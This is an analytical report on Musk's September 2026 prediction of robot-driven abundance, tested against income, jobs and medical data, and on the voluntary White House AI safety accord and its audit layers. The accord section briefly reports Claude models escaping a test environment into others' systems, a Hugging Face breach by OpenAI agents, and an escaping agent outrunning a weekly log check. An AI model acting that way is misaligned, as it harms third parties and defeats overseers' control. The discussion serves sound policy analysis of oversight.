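Musk had argued before the event that robots such as Optimus could eventually perform surgery, and in one 2026 discussion he said people worldwide could receive better care than human doctors can provide today. The reasoning is that AI could diagnose patients anywhere at little cost, while robots could do the physical work in places with too few doctors and nurses.

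Little of what he said on 29 September was new in substance, but this time he was standing next to a president whose government could influence how the gains are shared. He was also more reassuring about work than earlier in the year. He spoke of changing roles and strong demand for people, and left out the bumpy years and the social unrest, at least in the words that Mark and Stanciuc quote.

### How definite the prediction was

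Musk gave no date in those quotations. He had been more specific about AI's abilities at Davos, where he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and smarter than all of humanity together within five years. Those forecasts do not cover when ordinary people would notice a higher income. Without a date for that, nobody can show that his prediction of abundance has failed.

He gave no numerical probability either. "By far the most likely outcome" ranks abundance well above each alternative, but it doesn't mean abundance is nearly certain. Someone who gave abundance a 40% chance and six other outcomes 10% each could honestly use the same words. Musk evidently takes some bad outcomes seriously, since he had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown and at Davos referred to a *Terminator* scenario that nobody wanted.

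A high probability would be hard to justify because the vision requires many advances. Hilotin's list includes much more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, plentiful energy and computing power, and AI-assisted medicine that is clearly better in many areas. If each of these five had a 90% chance and they were independent, the chance of getting all five would be 59%. They are not independent, since very capable AI would make the others easier, so the chance of all five would be higher than that. This calculation also doesn't account for who would get the output.

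Musk said that robots and superintelligence would do the work and provide the medical care, but he did not explain how the results would reach everyone in the world.

At the end of the Davos conversation, Musk said that, for quality of life, it was better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". This may be good advice for living happily, but it is a poor rule for forecasting and a reason to treat his "most likely" with some caution.

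### What he stands to gain

Musk would profit from almost every part of the future he describes. Tesla is developing the robots, and he also has an AI business, xAI. Rugaber and colleagues note that his social network, X, has its own AI model, Grok. At Davos he said solar power was the way to overcome the shortage of electricity, and that Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards making up to 100 gigawatts of solar equipment a year. He also predicted that data centres in space could make economic sense within a few years, and SpaceX sells the rockets that would launch them.

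Musk can benefit from predicting abundance now, because investors who expect billions of robots will pay more for Tesla shares today, even if the robots arrive decades late or never. His medical promise can also raise the share price, since it is partly a claim about what Optimus will be able to do.

None of this shows that he is insincere. He has repeated the prediction since 2023 and has committed his companies to building the machines it requires, which is what someone who believed it would do. People who build a technology may understand its prospects better than outsiders. But he gains when people believe that robots will produce enormous wealth, and he would be among those paying the most if governments taxed the owners of robots to share it. There is no evidence that this is why he skipped the question of distribution, but he had less to gain from raising it than the reporter did.

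## Testing the prediction on income, jobs and medical care

Musk predicted that ordinary people will have a high income, will still find work as jobs change, and will get better medical care than he gets now. He gave no figures, but it is still possible to estimate what the high income would require and see which way employment and medicine were heading in late 2026.

### What a high income for everyone would take

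Suppose a high income means $100,000 a year for every adult, and the money comes from a fixed share of national output. If N adults each receive T dollars and the share is s, then the output needed is

*Y = N × T / s*

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the payments would cost $27 trillion a year. For that to be 20% of output, output would have to reach $135 trillion. Ball State University's *Gross Domestic Product* puts output at $31.4 trillion a year at the end of 2025, so the economy would have to become about 4.3 times as large.

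A 20% share of output is somewhat more than all federal taxes raise now, but at present it would give each adult only about $23,300, which is closer to a basic income than a high one. Paying every adult $100,000 today would take 86% of everything the country produces. That is more than all consumer spending, which came to $21.4 trillion a year, or about $79,000 per adult. So Musk is right that a high income for everyone needs far more output.

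How long the growth would take depends mostly on its speed. If output grows by a fraction g each year from its present level Y₀, the wait in years is

*ln(Y / Y₀) / ln(1 + g)*

Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If Americans keep working the same number of hours, the wait is 70 years at that rate of productivity growth and 15 years at 10%.

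| Yearly growth in output | Wait if the share is 20% | Wait if the share is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (productivity over the past year) | 70 years | 37 years |
| 3.6% (productivity in the latest quarter, as a yearly rate) | 41 years | 22 years |
| 10% | 15 years | 8 years |

The economy has grown a little since the end of 2025, which shortens the longest wait by two or three years and barely changes the shortest. The choice of share matters much more, since doubling it shortens the wait by 33 years if growth is slow but only seven if growth is fast. The outcome therefore depends more on politics the further robots fall short of Musk's prediction.

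Growth of 10% a year would be extraordinary for the United States. China grew almost that fast for decades, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. A country that already uses the most advanced technology would probably need a new source of labour to match that rate, and Musk expects robots to provide it.

The 2026 figures showed little sign of that. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), the source of the 3.6% rate, reports a rate of 0.3% for manufacturing, where one would expect robots to show up early. Output as a whole grew at a yearly rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but at 2.2%, 2.5% and 0.2% in the three quarters before that, according to the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. Over the full year that comes to about 2.3%. None of this rules out a sudden acceleration later, since robots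 that build robots would add very little to output until there were a great many of them.

*Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Musk proposed paying people straight from the Treasury and argued that AI and robots could raise productivity enough to prevent inflation. This argument matters if the government creates the money instead of raising it through taxes. It is sound to a point, because prices need not rise if the supply of goods grows as fast as spending. But $27 trillion of new money a year would add 86% to spending in an economy of today's size, so output would have to grow before the payments began or at the same time.

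The commentator Mark called the September remarks socialist. The June proposal also makes that charge a little less unfair than it looks from those remarks alone. The best reply is that socialism usually means public ownership of industry, and Treasury payments would leave the robots privately owned.

### Cheaper goods and scarce land

The fall in prices that Musk expects would not in itself shorten the wait, even though people might then need less than $100,000. If the price of everything halved, $50,000 would buy what $100,000 buys now, but the country's output would also sell for half as much, so a 20% share of it would raise half as much money. The growth rates in the table already count cheaper production, because statisticians adjust them for changes in prices.

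Falling prices shorten the wait only if the things recipients buy become cheaper compared with output as a whole. Let r be that relative price, equal to 1 today. The formula becomes

*Y = N × T × r / s*

If r falls to 0.5, the output needed falls to $67.5 trillion, which would take 37 years to reach at 2.1% growth or eight at 10%. If r rises to 1.5, the output needed rises to $202.5 trillion, which would take 90 years at 2.1% growth or 20 at 10%.

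Housing could easily push r up. Someone with a $100,000 budget might spend $40,000 on rent in a popular city and $60,000 on things that robots can make, such as food, clothes and furniture. If robots cut the price of those things by 90%, the same life costs $46,000. But housing is now 87% of the budget, and making everything else free would save only another $6,000. If the rent then doubles, the total rises to $86,000 and most of the saving goes to the landlord.

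Rents might well rise like that, because as people in a city become richer, they bid against one another for the same central land. The same is true of beachfront, seats at a cup final and places at a famous university. Robots could weaken the effect by putting up taller buildings cheaply, and self-driving cars could make a long commute more bearable. But in many cities, planning rules, which robots cannot change, limit building at least as much as construction costs do.

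Consumer prices as a whole were still rising in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

### The missing white-collar jobs

At the press briefing, Musk cited steady unemployment as a sign of strong demand for people. Unemployment figures count only people who have no job and are looking for one. They leave out graduates who stay on at university, or who wanted an office job but work in a bar, so hiring can weaken for a long time without the rate moving much.

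This seems to have been happening in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers had mostly stopped hiring people rather than laid them off.

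The figures are much better evidence that the jobs are missing than that AI took them. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may have contributed. The timing supports these explanations, at least for the early part of the decline, since the AI models of April 2023 could do very little office work unaided. The 1.5 million figure also depends on assuming that growth would have continued in a straight line, which is doubtful in an ageing country.

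The report's figures for beginners come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate AI's effect, because the industries that adopted AI fastest probably include some that overhired during the pandemic.

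Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US was founded to help workers through an upheaval, so it has some reason to find one, and its caveats about the cause are more believable as a result.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to sort 321 occupations by how much AI they involve. They then compared how pay and employment changed after 2023 in the high-use and low-use occupations, using data from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the high-use occupations, but they detected no effect on employment. They infer that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of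 cutting staff. They estimate the loss to workers at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million people, or about $4,800 each.

The loss fell mainly on low earners. Wage growth fell by 10.7% in the bottom quarter of earners and by 24.3% among service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. This pattern is slightly suspect because low-paid workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely anyway. The comparison between occupations removes that problem only if low-paid workers in high-use and low-use occupations would otherwise have had similar wage growth. If the result is right, these workers lost income even though they kept their jobs, which raises a difficulty for Musk's prediction.

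Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), published a week before the lunch, describes three scenarios that Anthropic drew up for American employment. In the headline scenario, one in five white-collar jobs would disappear over four years. That would be about 6.4 million of the 31.9 million jobs cited above, more than four times the present shortfall. This is a scenario, not a prediction, and Anthropic sells the technology whose power it is estimating.

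The consultancy McKinsey was more optimistic in *Workforce in motion*, a report published on the day of the lunch. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, which is close to Musk's "evolution of roles". But they also estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may have to move to new ones, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Over 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the workforce. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, which an office clerk who wanted to become a nurse, for example, would first have to earn.

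### The share of income that goes to workers

The figures on who receives the income from production are the most relevant to the gap in Musk's argument. In the third quarter of 2026, workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the United States. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

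The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure, which covers businesses outside farming, is higher but has fallen in the same way.

| Period | Labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54% to 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

Phillips (2026) gives the 1960 figure and the range since 2010 in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Crosby (2026) gives the 2000 figure in *A new low for American workers* and notes that 52.8% is the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

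AI cannot have caused most of this decline. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in November that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Most of the fall had happened by 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growing power of a few large companies, but disagree about how much each contributed. AI could account for some of the last one or two percentage points, either by replacing workers or by producing enormous profits for chip makers, but it is impossible to tell which from the share alone.

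Pay can also rise while workers' share of output falls. If output grows by 4% and pay by 3%, workers are better off but their share shrinks. Something like this happened in the third quarter. Output per hour grew at a yearly rate of 3.6%, while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, Newsroom America reports, which implies that hourly pay grew by about 2.9%. After subtracting the 2.1% rise in consumer prices, workers gained roughly 0.8%, less than a quarter of the gain in what they produced. One quarter's figures are noisy and statisticians revise them, so the exact fraction deserves little weight.

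Profits, meanwhile, rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. This shows that the gains from rising output were not shared evenly in 2026, and there is no obvious reason why more capable machines would reverse that without some change in who owns them or in how the government taxes and spends. Musk was describing a future economy, so the figures do not refute his prediction.

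### Wages when machines can do everything

The 2026 data come from an economy in which people still do most of the work. There is only theory for an economy in which machines could do nearly all of it, but that theory clarifies when Musk's comparison with the human computers holds.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform every task people can. They treat work as a list of tasks ordered by complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Automation crowds people into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But the economy also accumulates more equipment, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and pushes wages up. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't do. If machines can eventually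 do every task, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation moves faster than investment.

When machines replaced the human computers, harder tasks remained for people to move to. Musk's analogy therefore holds only while there is valuable work that machines can't do cheaply, and he himself expects machines to take over most of that work.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that machines can already do all economically valuable work. He finds that wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot costs $30,000, lasts for 15,000 hours of work and uses $1 of electricity and repairs an hour. It does the job for $3 an hour, so an employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more than that, which is about $6,000 a year for full-time work. Restrepo also finds that labour's share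 of income approaches zero, because the supply of computing power keeps growing while the supply of people doesn't.

Workers could still be paid even if their share of income fell towards zero. If computing power stays scarce and valuable, a person whose work frees some of it for other uses can still earn a decent wage. And $6,000 might buy a lot when robots make most things, but it might not cover much rent.

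People who expect work to survive have two good arguments. One is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires a secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. It may likewise make sense to use AI systems for more valuable work and leave some tasks to people. The principle implies that people will have something worth selling, but not how much they will be paid for it. The surgeon would stop hiring secretaries if she could make a copy of herself for less than a secretary's salary.

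The other argument is that customers sometimes want a human being. People watch human chess players although computers have played better for decades, and many parents would prefer a human nursery teacher to an excellent robot. Such jobs could pay very well in a rich society, since customers would have more to spend, but no one knows how many people they could employ. The argument also assumes that customers have money, so it cannot explain how everyone would get an income.

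If wages do shrink, people's living standards will depend on what they own. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can fully replace labour, wealth will concentrate in ever fewer hands unless governments tax it heavily. One objection is that heavy taxes on capital would slow the investment that abundance depends on, or drive it abroad. That is a serious drawback, but an economy growing at 10% a year could bear to lose a point or two of growth more easily than one growing at 2%.

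Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, objects to replacing wages with government cash payments at all. In an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown, he argues that governments should aim for full employment and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He points out that when employers compete for workers, people can choose between offers and demand better pay and conditions, which is bargaining power that someone living on a government payment doesn't have.

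Sperling has the better plan for the next several years, while care homes are short of staff and no machine can bathe an elderly patient safely. The best reply on Musk's behalf works only once his robots exist and can do the caring and teaching too. The government would then be paying people to do work that a machine could do better, when it could give them the money and let them spend the day as they liked.

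### What AI and robots can do in medicine

Musk predicts that machines will be able to give better medical care than the rich can buy now, and that everyone will get it. The two claims need separate evidence.

The claim about ability has some strong support. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms.

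Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Doctors therefore also look at interval cancers, which are found between two screenings and are often dangerous ones that the first screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial has not shown that AI saves lives, although it would be surprising if it made no difference.

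The interim finding that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% may be the most encouraging result for Musk's prediction, since it would let the same staff screen many more women. The trial recruited its participants in 2021 and 2022, so its software is also several generations behind what is available now. But reading scans suits AI unusually well, because the input is an image, the question is narrow and a doctor remains responsible for the answer. Sweden also routinely invites women to be screened, and the software played no part in that.

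Physical care is a harder problem. Musk thinks robots such as Optimus could eventually perform surgery, but an operation has many steps, and a mistake in any of them can injure the patient.

In a hypothetical operation with 20 steps, a robot that got each step right 96% of the time would complete all 20 without an error only 44% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Real robots can notice and correct some mistakes, so this calculation overstates how often they would fail, but some surgical mistakes, such as a cut artery, leave very little time to correct them. Patients also differ, so a robot could not simply repeat the same movements.

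Hilotin makes this criticism more generally, writing that nobody has yet demonstrated the technology, the economics or the means of distribution on the scale Musk envisions. Musk could fairly answer that this is true of every forecast about something new, and that a sceptic in 2022 could have said the same about AI writing most of a company's code. That is a good answer on the technology, where progress has been fast and the direction is clear, but a weak one on distribution, which has no comparable trend to extrapolate.

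### Who gets the care

In the United States, access to medical care already falls far short of medical ability. In response to Musk's promise, Stanciuc points out that the country spent $14,775 per person on healthcare in 2024, nearly double the average for similarly rich countries, but American lives are about 3.7 years shorter. Stanciuc adds that some 26.7 million Americans, about 8% of the population, had no health insurance at any time in 2025.

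Her most telling figure is the three million members that Affordable Care Act insurance plans have lost since extra subsidies expired in January 2026. The act, passed in 2010, subsidises cover for people who don't get it from an employer or a government programme. Medicine had not got worse, but patients had to pay more, and that alone made many of them drop their cover, though some will have found insurance elsewhere.

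Part of her comparison is weaker evidence against Musk's prediction than it looks. Americans die younger partly because of shootings, car crashes, drug overdoses and obesity, and better hospitals can prevent only some of those deaths. The strongest reply to her is that Musk expects AI to remove high prices. People need insurance because treatment can cost more than they have. If a reliable diagnosis costs a few cents, nobody needs an insurer to pay for it, and the reporter's objection about people without jobs becomes much weaker.

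Advice, diagnosis and the monitoring of long-term illness could plausibly become cheap. That would be a great benefit in countries where many people never see a doctor, provided they have a phone and an internet connection. Treatment would probably stay expensive for longer, partly because a company with a patent can charge far more for a drug than it costs to make. Cheap diagnosis could increase total spending for a while by finding illnesses that would otherwise go untreated.

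Robots would also have to lower the cost of physical treatment, and hospitals or insurers would have to pass on the savings. Until then, a person without an income could get a better diagnosis than Musk gets today and still be unable to afford treatment.

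## The safety accord the executives signed

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures, which is why Basu describes one page and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes two. Trump posted both pages on Truth Social that Tuesday. Most reports call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI that quotes the text at length, gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

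Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and had people on the lunch guest list.

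The accord is separate from the executive order renaming AI, although at least one press report treated the signed pages as part of that order. Trump issued both documents on the same day, and both have "super intelligence" in their titles. But an executive order is an instruction from the president to the government, and only he signs it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the renaming order as a change of terminology, whereas the accord is about how companies control their models. Trump also signed the accord first, and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "separate". The distinction matters because an executive order binds federal agencies, but the accord binds no one.

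"Super intelligence" in the accord's title has the administration's usual broad meaning, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.

### What the signatories promised

The text opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then put four layers of controls and audits in place:

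1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal checking team. Employees with real authority confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that the company fixes any problems.
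3. An outside audit. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices as models improve. The clauses that reporters quoted or summarised set no deadlines, and they don't specify how often the outside audit should happen.

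The passage on hacking responds to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* misprints a phrase in the accord as "intended ways", which reverses its meaning.

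Reporters also disagreed about how demanding the accord is. ANI writes that it "mandates" the four layers, while *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) calls them recommendations. The signatories state that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not any law requires it. That is stronger than a recommendation, but it isn't a mandate, because nobody can compel them.

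Deutscher adds that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024, but the committee did not prevent the Hugging Face breach.

### What the four layers leave open

The accord's design resembles the rules for corporate accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Since then, listed American companies have had to maintain internal controls over their financial reporting, and most large ones have had to have an outside auditor examine them. Independent directors oversee the auditor. Borrowing this model for AI makes sense because executives under pressure to launch a product are tempted to ignore bad news, much as executives under pressure to report a profit are.

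However, financial audits work partly because published standards define what counts as a serious weakness, a federal oversight board inspects the audit firms, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no equivalent of these, though the companies might eventually develop standards through their regular meetings. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

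The external auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's only safeguard against escaping agents is an engineer who reads the activity log every Friday. An auditor could truthfully report that the engineer had never missed a Friday, even though an agent that escaped on Monday would have four days to do damage. A good auditor would point this out anyway, but the company could comply with the accord's wording without asking for that opinion.

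The company also appears to choose its own auditor and presumably pays it. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. The board committee is meant to counter this, but directors are not always independent of the chief executive. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace the board.

The accord's biggest omission is a limit on how fast companies improve their models. Musk and Amodei had both called for slower improvement that September, but both signed the accord without one. A company could meet all four commitments while improving its models as fast as it could. The controls might slow a company indirectly if they revealed a problem that took months to fix, but only if the company decided to wait for the fix.

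### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which means the signatories ought to keep their promise, but courts will not enforce it.

A promise to the government can become legally binding if Congress writes it into a statute, if an agency makes it a regulation under powers granted by Congress, or if the parties make a contract. The accord is neither a statute nor a regulation, and Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump's signature brought it publicity but did not make it legally binding. The accord would also make a poor contract. Each side to a contract normally gives something in exchange, and the terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. The companies received no specific benefit for signing, at least publicly, and a judge would have trouble deciding whether a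 set of controls was "robust".

He also said of the accord, "It's almost like a constitution," a remark that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* put in its headline. As a legal comparison this is badly wrong, because a constitution is a country's highest law and courts can strike down whatever conflicts with it. Trump may have meant only that the accord is a short founding document whose details would come later. That fairly describes its general principles and plan for regular meetings, although a constitution also specifies who makes the later rules and who settles disputes about them.

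A voluntary promise can still have indirect legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices. State attorneys general have similar powers. Investors can sue if a listed company misleads them about something important. Someone harmed by an AI model could also cite the accord in court as evidence of the precautions the industry considers reasonable.

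The last possibility is realistic, because OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm filed it under a California law on computer access, and argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. While the law is unclear, a written list of precautions could be quite useful to a plaintiff.

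### If a company skipped its audit

Suppose one signatory plans an outside audit for March. In February a rival announces a stronger model, so the executives cancel the audit and launch their own new model early.

People inside the company would know first. The internal checking team would probably notice, and the board committee would not receive the report it was due. The directors could insist on the audit, delay the launch or dismiss the executives. But the signatories promised only that the committee would get problems fixed, not that they would publish the audit or send it to the government. The directors could therefore decide that a later audit was good enough and tell nobody.

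Outsiders would have to rely on a leak, or on a disappointed auditor who was free to talk. Other signatories might ask about the audit at their regular meetings. Rivals have a commercial reason to expose a company that skips an audit, but a rival that had skipped its own would have reason to keep quiet.

In a similar case, OpenAI's executives reportedly brushed aside safety warnings. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the New York Times, the executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. The public learned of this months later from a newspaper. Executives find it harder to bypass a board committee that hears directly from the people running the controls, so the accord might have helped, but only if the directors had been willing to overrule management.

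If the skipped audit became public, the company would face no penalty under the accord, which states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International. The company might not even have broken its promise, because the accord sets no schedule for audits. The company could say that it still intended to hold one, or that one it held two years earlier was enough.

The consequences would then depend on what else the company had done:

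| Circumstance | Who could act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The company merely missed the audit | Customers and the press | Embarrassment, perhaps lost business |
| It told the public that the audit had taken place | The FTC or a state attorney general | A case for deception |
| It misled shareholders about the audit | Investors or the securities regulator | A lawsuit or a fine |
| Its model later harmed someone | The victim | A stronger claim for negligence |
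| Its published safety plan under California law promised the audit | California's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed exactly a year before the lunch, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whereas the accord seems to leave the term undefined. A $1 million fine under the law would be trivial for any of the six companies, but a state official can sue over a broken promise, which nobody can do under the accord alone.

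Trump was relying on the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab" bad actors. Duball points out that he left out the FTC, the agency best placed to act against a company that lied about an audit. Criminal investigators could do little about a company that had only skipped an audit.

The administration could also punish a company informally, much as it had used export controls against Anthropic in June, so a signatory might take its promise more seriously than the text requires. But this pressure depends on whether the president is annoyed with a particular company, and one on good terms with him could skip its audit with little to fear.

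### Whether the accord could become law

The signatories addressed this in one sentence: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The sentence sets no timetable and doesn't commit the companies to supporting a bill or Trump to signing one, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reads too much into the sentence when it says the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

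At the press briefing, Trump gave the models' complexity as one reason for his reluctance: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He was presumably thinking of government inspectors, but the objection, if sound, would also apply to the outside auditors in the accord he had just signed. Complexity is a good reason to recruit inspectors with technical skill and give them time and access, but it does not show that companies should be the only judges of their own work.

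The House seemed unlikely to act soon. Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Newsweek was more hopeful and reported that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement on AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America. Both could be right if members agree that they want a law but disagree about its contents. Johnson's argument also weakens the case for the accord. If technical progress can make a detailed report obsolete within two years, it can do the same to a voluntary standard, while a law could at least require an agency to keep the rules up to date.

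A bill could build on state and federal drafts, which both include internal controls and outside auditors, according to The News International. It would mainly need to add a definition of the companies covered, a schedule for audits, rules on who may carry them out, a duty to report the results to the government, and penalties.

The previous round of voluntary pledges is a mildly discouraging precedent. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, made safety commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Nvidia joined that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial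 Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action".

The following month, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on the first day of his second term. The accord goes further than the similar pledges that five of the six companies made in 2023 in how it organises oversight within each company, particularly by involving the board, but it doesn't settle who will hold the companies accountable.

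### Supporters and critics

The signatories differed over how much they had achieved. Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one" and that companies were creating technology to make AI safer as well as more capable. Zuckerberg was more modest, calling the accord a start and saying, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do." Amodei also called it a start. He said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion, but that by working with the president "we can win safely".

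In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for this view, since companies know their models better than officials do and can change a voluntary standard within weeks when a new danger appears, while Congress might take years. Safety staff can also cite a public promise when their managers are in a hurry.

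Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the accord's main weakness. Flexibility is valuable when a company uses it to deal with a new danger, but it also lets the company choose an easy audit. Londono's case would be much stronger if the companies had to publish the audit results, because outsiders could then see how they were using that flexibility.

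Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants much more than the accord. Duball quotes him arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between companies can reduce the harm from AI. "Only" is too strong, since a company can make its models safer without any law. But he is right that the accord doesn't change the race dynamics, because it gives a company that slows down for safety no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

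Newsweek's commentary makes a weaker argument. According to *Media Monitor*, it objects that AI cannot grasp morality and that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. The first objection is irrelevant because the accord is supposed to bind executives, not their models. The second is a fair worry, although companies often keep voluntary promises when customers or employees care about them. All six companies employ people who do care, and more than a thousand AI company employees had signed the July letter on pacing.

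### What happened afterwards

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with JD Vance and Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group could ask the accord's signatories for their audit reports, but the signatories have not promised to hand them over.

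Two of the companies then went further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR access similar to that of its own staff. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic cannot veto the six employees' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

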